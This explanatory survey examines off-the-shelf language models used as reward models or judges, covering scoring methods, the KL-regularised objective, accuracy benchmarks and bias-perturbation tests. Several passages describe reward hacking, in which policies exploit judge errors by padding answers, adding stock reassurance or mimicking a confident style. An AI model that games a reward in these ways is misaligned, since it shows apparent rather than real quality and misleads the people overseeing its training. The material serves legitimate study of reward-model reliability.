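# Off-the-shelf language models as reward models: inherited biases and limits

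## What it means to use an off-the-shelf language model as a reward model

A reward model assigns a number to an answer that a language model has written, and training then shifts the language model toward answers that earn higher numbers. Developers usually build a reward model by training it on many thousands of human judgements. They can instead give a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, an answer and written grading instructions, then use the grade it returns as the reward. A general-purpose model used this way is an off-the-shelf judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses "off-the-shelf" to describe a model that has been pre-trained or instruction-tuned for general use but not fine-tuned for the particular task.

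When an off-the-shelf language model is used as a reward model, its grades may reflect biases it acquired while training for other tasks, and the model trained on those grades may acquire them too. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that biases can pass from the judge into the preference labels and that reinforcement learning can then amplify them.

### The stages of training, and where the reward enters

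Training a language model begins with pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The resulting model continues text and often answers questions badly. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, produces George W. Bush's name and then rambling text about state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the research institute Ai2, answers in two sentences.

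Post-training includes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between answers, traditionally through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer stage applies reinforcement learning to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods were reused for ChatGPT, was trained with about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts with competing answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

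That last step is a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model gives the whole answer a single score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the answer more probable if its score was better than average and less probable if it was worse. The loop repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches. In the simplest version, the update uses no other information about the answer's quality. If a polite opening raises the score, polite openings become more frequent, even if nobody meant to reward them.

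### A trained reward model and a prompted judge

To build the usual kind of reward model, developers start from a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. They then train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the one that people preferred. The link between scores and preferences comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a hidden strength and the probability of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores:

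$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Writing $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the training loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

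An off-the-shelf judge has no such training. Its weights stay frozen, and only the prompt adapts it to the task of judging. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers and to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also instructs the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, to explain its comparison briefly, and to finish with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. Whether a model follows the instruction to ignore length has to be tested.

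*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, defines a judge as a function $J$ that takes one or more candidate answers and returns a result. Judging is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two and listwise with more. The survey also separates prompting a judge from tuning one, which means training it further on judgements by people or by a stronger model. A tuned judge is no longer off the shelf. Prompted and tuned judges can both be "generative", because *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for any reward model that writes out a critique from which the reward follows. It calls a model that outputs only a score discriminative.

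Developers can use the judge's verdicts to train the policy in two ways. In the older one, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge labels pairs of answers, developers train an ordinary reward model on those labels, and the policy trains against that reward model. Lee and colleagues observe that this amounts to distilling the judge into a smaller scorer. Their alternative, direct RLAIF, drops the intermediate model and queries the judge about every answer during training. This avoids a problem they call staleness, in which the policy's answers become less and less like the early ones the reward model was trained on. A frozen judge was never trained on those early answers, so it avoids this problem, but it is not necessarily accurate on the later ones.

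### From a verdict to a number

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, but a language model judge produces text. There are several ways to convert that text into a number, and they can rank the same pair of answers differently. Suppose a judge evaluates two summaries of the same article, A and B. The figures below are invented.

The simplest method is to ask the judge to score each summary from 1 to 10 and use the number it writes as the reward. If two summaries both get a 7, the rewards tie, and the policy learns nothing about which summary is better.

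Behind the written 7, however, stands a probability for every possible score. For A the judge may give 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3. For B the probabilities may be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Lee and colleagues use the mean of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Summary A now gets 7.1 and B gets 6.7. Lee and colleagues then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, which on a linear scale gives 0.36 for A and 0.27 for B. The weighted mean preserves a difference that the written score rounds away, but computing it requires access to token probabilities. If a provider withholds them, a developer can ask for the score many times and average the results, which costs more.

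A third method puts a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a good summary?", and compares the logits of the two replies, the raw values from which a model computes its token probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}} = \log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

With logits of 3.2 for Yes and 1.7 for No, A scores 1.5, the difference between the two. With 2.9 and 1.9, B scores 1.0. Unlike the weighted mean, this difference has no upper limit. It keeps growing as the probability of Yes approaches one, so a policy can keep increasing its reward on an answer that the judge already rates as almost certainly good.

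In the pairwise method, the prompt contains both summaries. Lee and colleagues end it with "Preferred Response=", read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", and normalise them to add up to one. They found that the order of the summaries affected the result, especially with smaller judges, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If summary A gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, its average is 0.60, and the difference of 0.20 is due to order alone. Because the policy needs a reward for each individual answer, a developer can compare each answer with a fixed reference, or with several other answers to the same prompt, and use its average win rate.

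| Reading | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1 to 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Probability-weighted mean | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Yes-minus-No logit | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Win rate of one against the other, both orders | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Letting the judge reason before it answers complicates all the methods that use probabilities. In Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), *Constitutional AI*, the written reasoning usually named the winning option outright, so that option's probability was then close to one and no longer carried graded information. As a crude fix, the team clamped the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which gave better results than clamping them to between 20 and 80. Without written reasoning, they found that labels carrying the judge's actual probabilities worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. Lambert reports that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning and then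 select an answer, so this loss of gradation is a current concern.

### What optimisation does with the number

Developers rarely let a policy chase reward without restraint. They subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution over answers moves away from that of the starting policy. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $1/\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training then seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

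$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert uses $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, so his exponent is $r/\beta$, but the content is the same. To derive the formula, we write out the KL term and multiply the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0) - \beta r$ under $\pi$. That average equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution on the right-hand side above, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, the optimal $\pi$ is that distribution.

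The resulting policy gives each answer its probability under the starting policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds between any two answers change by a factor of $e^{\beta \Delta r}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward, so answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. An answer that the starting policy could never produce stays impossible, whatever its reward.

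On the rescaled weighted mean, summary A leads summary B by 0.089. If the starting policy produces them equally often and we ignore all other answers, the optimal policy writes A about 52 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, a change hardly anyone would notice. This rises to 71 percent at $\beta = 10$ and 99 percent at $\beta = 50$. The shift is fine if A earned its 0.4 points by being the better summary, but if A earned them by being longer, the policy now almost always writes the longer summary because of a gap that did not show in the written scores. Actual training only approximates the optimum, but it moves in this direction.

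### Where the method came from

Training on preferences written by a model goes back to *Constitutional AI*, from the AI company Anthropic. Bai and colleagues wanted a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They took 182,831 prompts that tend to provoke harmful replies and had a model write two answers to each. A second model, the feedback model, received both answers as options in a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?". Bai and colleagues used the probabilities the feedback model assigned to the two options as the label. They trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the feedback model influenced the policy indirectly, through the reward model.

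*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) removed that step by using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a stand-in for the reward function. The user writes a prompt once, before training, with a few examples or a description of the desired behaviour. During training, the language model evaluates what the learning agent does and returns the reward.

A few months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using language models as judges to evaluate chatbots, and reported that strong judges agreed with people about as often as human experts agreed with one another. It did not train a policy against the judges' verdicts. According to Lambert, the success of such judges in evaluation led many developers to use them in place of reward models, both to create preference data and to use it. Lee and colleagues then tested both labelling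 and direct scoring with judges from Google's PaLM 2 family.

Since late 2024, developers have also had judges score responses against rubrics, which are lists of criteria usually written for a single prompt. Lambert gives an example for a prompt asking for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Half of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts, and half are looser principles about clarity and style. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer, and they split one large judgement into many small ones.

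### The case for the method

Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a language model were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. By 2026, the gap was wider, according to Lambert's figures. A human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. The saving is largest when the judge labels a dataset once. A judge that scores every answer during training must run constantly, and Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model for their experiments with this direct scoring to save computation. Liu and colleagues also list latency as one of the practical burdens of reward models that write critiques.

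Speed matters as much to people who experiment. When the objective changes, human labels collected for the old one lose much of their value, and researchers have to recruit, instruct and pay raters again. With a language model as the judge, they can edit the prompt instead. When their policy's replies turned preachy, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles in the prompt to discourage accusatory answers. The behaviour seemed to improve, though they assessed this only by reading samples.

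Constitutional AI also argues that written principles are more transparent than human labels. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels or more, too many for anyone to read and summarize, whereas anyone can read 16 principles. This advantage is real but partial, because readers can see the principles but not how the judge applies them. A bias in the judge may affect every label without appearing in the principles.

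As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". Human raters disagree with one another and are sometimes inconsistent themselves, but much of this noise averages out with enough data. A language model judge gives more consistent labels, but its systematic errors don't average out however many labels it produces. Human raters have shared biases too, so the difference is one of degree.

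### "Off-the-shelf" and "reliable"

An off-the-shelf language model has already been trained, sometimes on human preferences. OpenAI put GPT-4 through post-training, including RLHF, before releasing it. If GPT-4 favours long answers when used as a judge, the cause may lie in its pre-training text or in the comparisons that human raters made during its post-training, and we can't tell which from its verdicts alone. There are fewer possible causes for judges that had less post-training. Bai and colleagues used a feedback model with only pre-training for most of their labels, and the PaLM 2 judges had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. Finding the origin of a bias requires comparing models before and after post-training. The same question arises for trained reward models, which also start as language models and may keep some of what they learned at that stage.

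The definition is less clear for recent models. Lambert writes that the leading language models now receive extensive training as judges, because their makers need this ability internally and customers use it heavily. A model that a developer takes off the shelf in 2026 may therefore already have been trained to judge. For such a model, "no training for that judging task" can only mean that the developer added none.

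People use "reliable" for at least three properties of a judge. The judge may agree with people, which Lee and colleagues measure as the share of pairs in which the judge and the human rater choose the same answer. It may be unaffected by features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. Or it may produce a better policy when its verdicts are used as the reward.

A judge can agree with people on a test set and still be a poor reward model. Suppose a judge only counts words and prefers the longer answer. It would agree with people most of the time on pairs where the better answer is usually longer, but it would fail if the worse answer were padded with empty sentences. It would be even worse as a reward, because a policy generates its own answers and would soon learn to pad them for a higher reward.

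Real judges are far better than this, but even a good judge does not remove the difficulty. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy in telling good answers from bad may not match its performance in use, including in reinforcement learning. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, treats the judge as a proxy for the probability that a human would prefer one answer to another. It also separates how well the proxy matches human judgement from how its bias affects later learning. Bai and colleagues met the second problem in their experiments. When they trained for too long against their reward model, the policy began adding stock reassurance to most of its replies to hostile prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One such sentence might pass as kindness in a single comparison,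 but a policy that adds it to nearly every reply is exploiting an error in the reward.

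## Accuracy tests against human preferences and known answers

### Agreement with people

The simplest test of a judge is how often it agrees with people, a measure that *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) finds in numerous studies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared judges' verdicts with votes from 58 experts on MT-Bench answers and from thousands of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots. GPT-4 and other strong judges agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

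A judge can match that level and still make errors. Suppose that one answer in every pair is more popular, and that each person independently votes for it with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so an agreement rate of 80 percent implies a $p$ of about 0.89. A judge that always chose the more popular answer would therefore agree with any one person 89 percent of the time. A judge that agrees with a person only 80 percent of the time misses the more popular answer on about one pair in nine, as a single person would.

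Agreement falls when the two answers are closer in quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 strong models as half of a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Excluding ties, GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, picked the answer the voter preferred in 67.7 percent of pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the same year, did so in 67.3 percent. The best trained reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6 percent. Some of the remaining third must be noise in the votes, since only one person voted on each pair. At least on this test, language models without special training as judges predicted human preferences as well as models trained for the purpose.

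The same verdicts were much more accurate in aggregate: when Frick and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices to rank the 20 models, the ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking. Each model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons, so errors on single pairs largely cancelled. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank chatbots and still be a questionable reward model, because a policy is rewarded for each answer separately. An accuracy of 68 percent also does not show how many of the errors are random and how many are systematic.

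### Questions with a known answer

Human votes are a poor standard for judging answers to hard technical questions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers checking a proof or a program under time pressure may favour whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. They propose that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" is wrong but still better than "1+1=2", because it responds to the question.

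To test the second criterion, Tan and colleagues took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and discarded questions it always or never got right. They used the rest to build 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers, so the judge can learn little from differences in style.

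Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It passes if it chooses the correct answer both times, or once with a tie on the other trial. Tan and colleagues compare the scores with a guessing rate of 50 percent, which assumes a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps its guess when the order is reversed. A judge that tossed a fair coin on each trial would pass 25 percent of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would pass none. GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent with a plain prompt, which is better than tossing a coin on each trial but not by enough to recommend it as a reward model for mathematics. It scored 56.6 percent with a prompt that has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two it is given.

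Models that reason at length before answering did far better. In the April 2025 revision of JudgeBench, DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 73.1 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6 percent at low reasoning effort and 80.9 percent at its highest, where it judged all 42 programming pairs correctly. Nobody had tuned these models on JudgeBench's task, so the weak 2024 results reflect the models of that time more than a limit on off-the-shelf judging.

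The trained reward models in the same test scored between 59 and 64 percent. One built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3 percent, while the off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9 percent. Tan and colleagues conclude that a small specialised model can judge the work of a stronger one. That seems right, but the scoring rule inflates the gap. A reward model scores each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers can't change its verdict, and guessing would score 50 percent.

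The other half of PPE also uses questions with checkable answers. It has 2,555 questions, with 32 answers to each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer in 68 percent of pairs with the longer of two judging prompts and in 59 percent with the shorter one. Athene-RM-70B scored 69 percent. Accuracy varied widely by subject. With the longer prompt, Claude was right on 86 percent of mathematics pairs but only 54 percent of programming pairs, where a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 74 percent. A baseline that used only length scored 46 percent overall, so the previous section's hypothetical word-counting judge would do worse than chance here.

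### What training to judge changes

The fairest way to measure the value of training is to test the same model before and after it. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of answers. The off-the-shelf model picked the better answer 52.25 percent of the time when asked directly, barely above chance, and 67.75 percent of the time when asked to reason first. The models trained on UltraFeedback reached about 73 to 74 percent. Changing the prompt therefore closed more than two thirds of the gap between the off-the-shelf model's direct answers and the trained models. However, UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback, so a higher score means closer agreement with another model's preferences, not necessarily with people's.

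One example shows the kind of error that training removed. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One assistant replies "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The off-the-shelf judge applies the criteria in its prompt, rates the second answer as more comprehensive and detailed, and selects it. The trained judge also describes the first answer as lacking detail, but selects it because the user asked for two species.

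Mahan and colleagues then tested the same models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The off-the-shelf model scored 60.60 percent when answering directly and 75.18 percent when reasoning (the paper later gives 77.8 percent). A version trained on UltraFeedback to name the winner without reasoning scored 78.9 percent, so its lead of about six points on familiar data shrank to between one and four. A version trained to reason kept more of its lead, scoring 81.9 percent. To train it, the team sampled many written judgements from the model itself and taught it to prefer those that reached the right verdict over those that reached the wrong one. Training it only to imitate the successful judgements produced almost no gain.

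Narrower training data made the problem worse. After training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, the conventional reward models scored about 94 percent on held-out pairs from that dataset, compared with 68.8 percent for the off-the-shelf judge. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, nominally the same subject, the off-the-shelf judge scored 76.6 percent and the Bradley–Terry reward model did worse than chance. The version trained to reason scored 87.2 percent on those questions, but 75.0 percent on the other RewardBench categories, slightly below the off-the-shelf judge's 78.0. The conventional models probably generalized poorly because a model trained only to output a score can lower its loss with any cue that separates the training pairs, and a cue that works in one dataset may favor the worse response in another. This weakness makes staleness more damaging in reinforcement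 learning.

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, reached a similar conclusion about judges trained to imitate verdicts. They argue that training a judge on one task with a fixed prompt template turns it into a task-specific classifier that is overfitted to its data and can't generally replace GPT-4. Judges with different architectures but the same training labels agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. As a remedy, Huang and colleagues tested measuring the trained judge's confidence and sending the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. Results on JudgeBench support their argument for judges of that generation. PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, all trained to judge, scored between 13 and 40 percent, well below GPT-4o. Several of them were built on weak early models, which explains part of the gap.

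Later training methods have done better. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two Llama models to reason about pairs of answers. The training data were 22,000 synthetic pairs. For ordinary chat prompts, a model wrote the worse answer in response to a distorted version of the instruction, and for mathematics the worse answer had the wrong result. To discourage order effects, the judge received one of its rewards only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks below, tests whether a judge notices small differences in content when the answers also differ in style. Scores are percentages.

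| Judge | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, off the shelf | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| The same after J1 training | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, off the shelf | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| The same after J1 training | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| o1-mini, off the shelf | 65.7 | 71.3 | 87.1 | 80.8 | 64.2 |
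| DeepSeek-R1, off the shelf | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 |

Training improved both models' scores on every test, but unevenly. The larger model gained 11 points on JudgeBench and less than half a point in predicting human votes. DeepSeek-R1, which is roughly ten times larger, beat both trained judges without this training on every test except RewardBench. A developer who can afford a strong reasoning model may therefore gain little from training a smaller judge beyond a lower cost per verdict.

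Scores depend so much on the test procedure that differences of a few points between papers mean very little. Off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 8B gets 69.5 percent on RewardBench in the table, but 60.60 or 75.18 percent in the tests by Mahan and colleagues, who took a majority vote over 32 samples when the model reasoned. On JudgeBench, it gets 32.3 percent in the table and 40.9 percent with the prompt that Tan and colleagues used.

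### Old baselines and current judges

Claims that trained judges now surpass the best off-the-shelf ones often depend on which off-the-shelf judges are included in the comparison. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a trained judge with 8 billion parameters that averages 81.5 percent over RewardBench and RM-Bench. The strongest off-the-shelf judge it is compared with, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, averages 79.6 percent. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.1 percent for a judge of the same size, against the same GPT-4o result. DeepSeek-R1's two scores in the table above average 89.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but prompts alone are unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. Both papers provide useful evidence that a small model can match an off-the-shelf judge from 2024 at low cost,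 but neither shows that it can match one from 2026.

*RankJudge* (2026) rates 21 judges on pairs of multi-turn conversations, using a scale like the one for chess players. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first with 1959 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 second with 1867. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models of its time at writing answers, comes eleventh with 1510, below the company's cheaper Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depends partly on which model generated the conversations. When Opus 4.7 generated them instead, it rose to third place and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. JudgeBench found the opposite effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64.3 to 44.8 percent on pairs it had written itself, probably because JudgeBench keeps only the questions that the writing model sometimes gets wrong. In both tests, a judge's score on its own output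 is a poor guide to its score on other models' output.

Current judges still diverge from experts on specialised work. In *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal tasks, correlations between GPT-5.1's scores and those of human experts ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed rubric raised the judge's correlation with human graders from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the answers. Because training depends on differences between answers, this would distort the reward only if the judge overrated some kinds of answer more than others. With a correlation of 0.62, that could easily be the case.

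Agreement among model judges is easier to obtain than agreement with human experts, and less informative. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same 1,000 tool-use tasks. They gave mean pass rates of 65.4, 62.3 and 63.9 percent, respectively, and ranked the tested models in much the same order. Judges with similar training could agree this closely while making the same errors.

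### Judging and solving

The case for using one model to supervise another often assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs of answers. Overall, the models were about as accurate at judging as at solving. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent of the questions and judged 56.6 percent of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6 percent and judged 64.3 percent. But judging was more accurate in mathematics, where GPT-4o judged 75 percent of the pairs correctly and solved 59 percent of the questions, and less accurate in programming, where Claude judged 64 percent of the pairs correctly and solved 88 percent of the problems. This may be because a false step in a calculation can be visible on the page, whereas a bug often appears only when someone runs the program.

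Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, tested language models as judges on three sets of mathematics problems. The judges saw two answers to each problem and had to decide whether both were correct, neither was, or only the first or second was. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90 percent of the time on primary-school problems and 61 percent of the time on competition problems. The four strongest judges recognised pairs of correct answers more than 95 percent of the time but had most difficulty when both answers were wrong. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because a policy facing a hard problem may produce only wrong answers, and the judge will tend to approve some of them.

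Stephan and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each judge, predicting its judging accuracy from its own problem-solving score and the scores of the two models it assessed. These scores explained at least 85 percent of the variation in accuracy. This is not strong evidence that judging depends on solving, because the judge's own score varied only from one dataset to another within each regression. Much of the fit must come from the strength of the assessed models. When both are strong, both answers are often correct, and such pairs are easy to judge.

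More worryingly, when exactly one answer was correct, some judges approached 100 percent accuracy if it came from the stronger model, but accuracy was often below 20 percent if it came from the weaker one. Stephan and colleagues suspect that the judges respond to the confident style of a capable model, and they could predict 70 to 75 percent of verdicts from simple linguistic features such as sequences of parts of speech. The judges reliably identified the better model, as GPT-4o did on PPE, but using them to select answers did not reliably improve the results. Having the judge solve the problem too and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked better.

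These judges were open models without extended reasoning, and o3-mini's JudgeBench score suggests that newer models would do better on the same problems. Reasoning models also solve more problems, so their improvement as judges fits the link between judging answers and solving problems. That link is loose, however, especially for conversations, where there may be nothing to solve. *RankJudge*, for example, ranks Opus 4.7 low.

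### What a reference answer adds

If a judge fails because it can't work out the answer, a developer can supply it. The longer prompts in JudgeBench and PPE instead have the judge write its own answer first, and they usually raised accuracy. The J1 judges learned during training to write their own reference answers. A reference written by the judge can repeat the judge's mistakes, though, so it helps less than an answer key, which adds information the judge lacked.

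Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much outside information helps a judge by giving it the same text with and without the source the text was supposed to follow. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the cost could not be estimated from its three retrieved passages. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when it saw only the reply, but when it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

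On a collection of claims with human labels, three judges achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive of the three, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it was much less accurate than the cheapest judge with it. A judge cannot detect a contradiction with a document it has not seen unless it already knows the facts. The judge can normally read the article when a policy learns to summarise, because the article is part of the prompt, but when a policy answers factual questions from memory, the judge usually has only its own memory to check against.

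A reference answer cannot always replace the source. Kumar and colleagues found that one helped on questions with a single correct answer. On news summaries, a judge given only a correct reference summary did no better than one given nothing (0.552 against 0.565), and adding a reference summary to the article removed 82 percent of the precision that the article had added. Many different summaries of an article can be good, and a judge given one of them may treat harmless differences as faults. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, disclose that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar set beforehand, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

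### What an accuracy score leaves out

An accuracy score averages over a fixed set of answers, while training pushes a policy toward the answers that score highest. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a feature that makes the judge badly overrate it. Only about 2 percent of random pairs include such an answer, so the feature barely lowers the judge's accuracy. But if the policy writes 32 answers to a prompt and training favours the top-scoring one, at least one of the 32 has the feature 28 percent of the time, and the judge will probably choose it. Frick and colleagues plotted the results of this kind of selection for trained reward models, and on programming problems many of the models began to pick worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

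Pairwise accuracy also measures only which answer the judge scored higher, not by how much, although the size of the gap determines how far training shifts the policy. Two judges that are each right on 80 percent of pairs can therefore produce very different policies if one is wrong by narrow margins and the other by wide ones.

A judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge that writes its own criteria, compares the answers on each, and then names a winner. When they rewarded it only for naming the right winner, its accuracy rose from 72.75 to 74.93 percent, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.62 to 54.28 percent. Whatever cue it relied on worked on the test pairs, but a policy could learn to exploit it. Among the leading reward models that Frick and colleagues used for training, higher RewardBench scores correlated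 with worse results.

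## Experiments that change an irrelevant feature of the answer

A judge may choose the better answer because it is more accurate, or because it came first, ran longer or sounded calmer. An accuracy score does not separate these causes. To separate them, researchers take a pair of answers the judge has already compared, change one feature that should not matter, and have the judge compare them again. They may swap the order of the two answers, pad one with redundant sentences, attach a citation to it, or add a note that most people prefer it. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so if verdicts change more often than they do when the original prompt is repeated, the alteration must be the cause.

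Researchers had found most of the known biases by 2024. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues described judges from 2023 that favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. Wang and colleagues studied the effect of answer order the same year in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined twelve biases in one benchmark, CALM, which automatically inserts a cue for each bias and measures how often the verdict stays the same. Even the strong judges of the time changed their verdicts in response to several of the cues.

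### The 2026 replication of CALM

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated nine of CALM's tests on seven off-the-shelf judges in October 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were also judges in CALM, and the other five are 2026 models. The prompt is nearly the same as the MT-Bench prompt described earlier, including the instruction to ignore order, length and names.

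Lukassen and colleagues started with 972 items. Of these, 533 are questions in mathematics and science, each with two answers written by GPT-4-Turbo that both reach the right result, one clear and one muddled. For example, the muddled answer to a question about the price of a pen halves the price of a book "and boom, you got the mag price". The other 439 are ordinary user requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from public preference data. The researchers made 13,251 altered prompts from these items and gave each judge every altered prompt once and every original prompt twice.

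Lukassen and colleagues also repaired two weaknesses of CALM. Its released data always show the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first answer would look accurate. The replication puts the better answer first in only half of the items. CALM also pads only the worse answer, so a judge that marks down padding gets more verdicts right, and this bias is mistaken for good judgement. The replication also pads the better answer, in a separate test, and does the same with citations.

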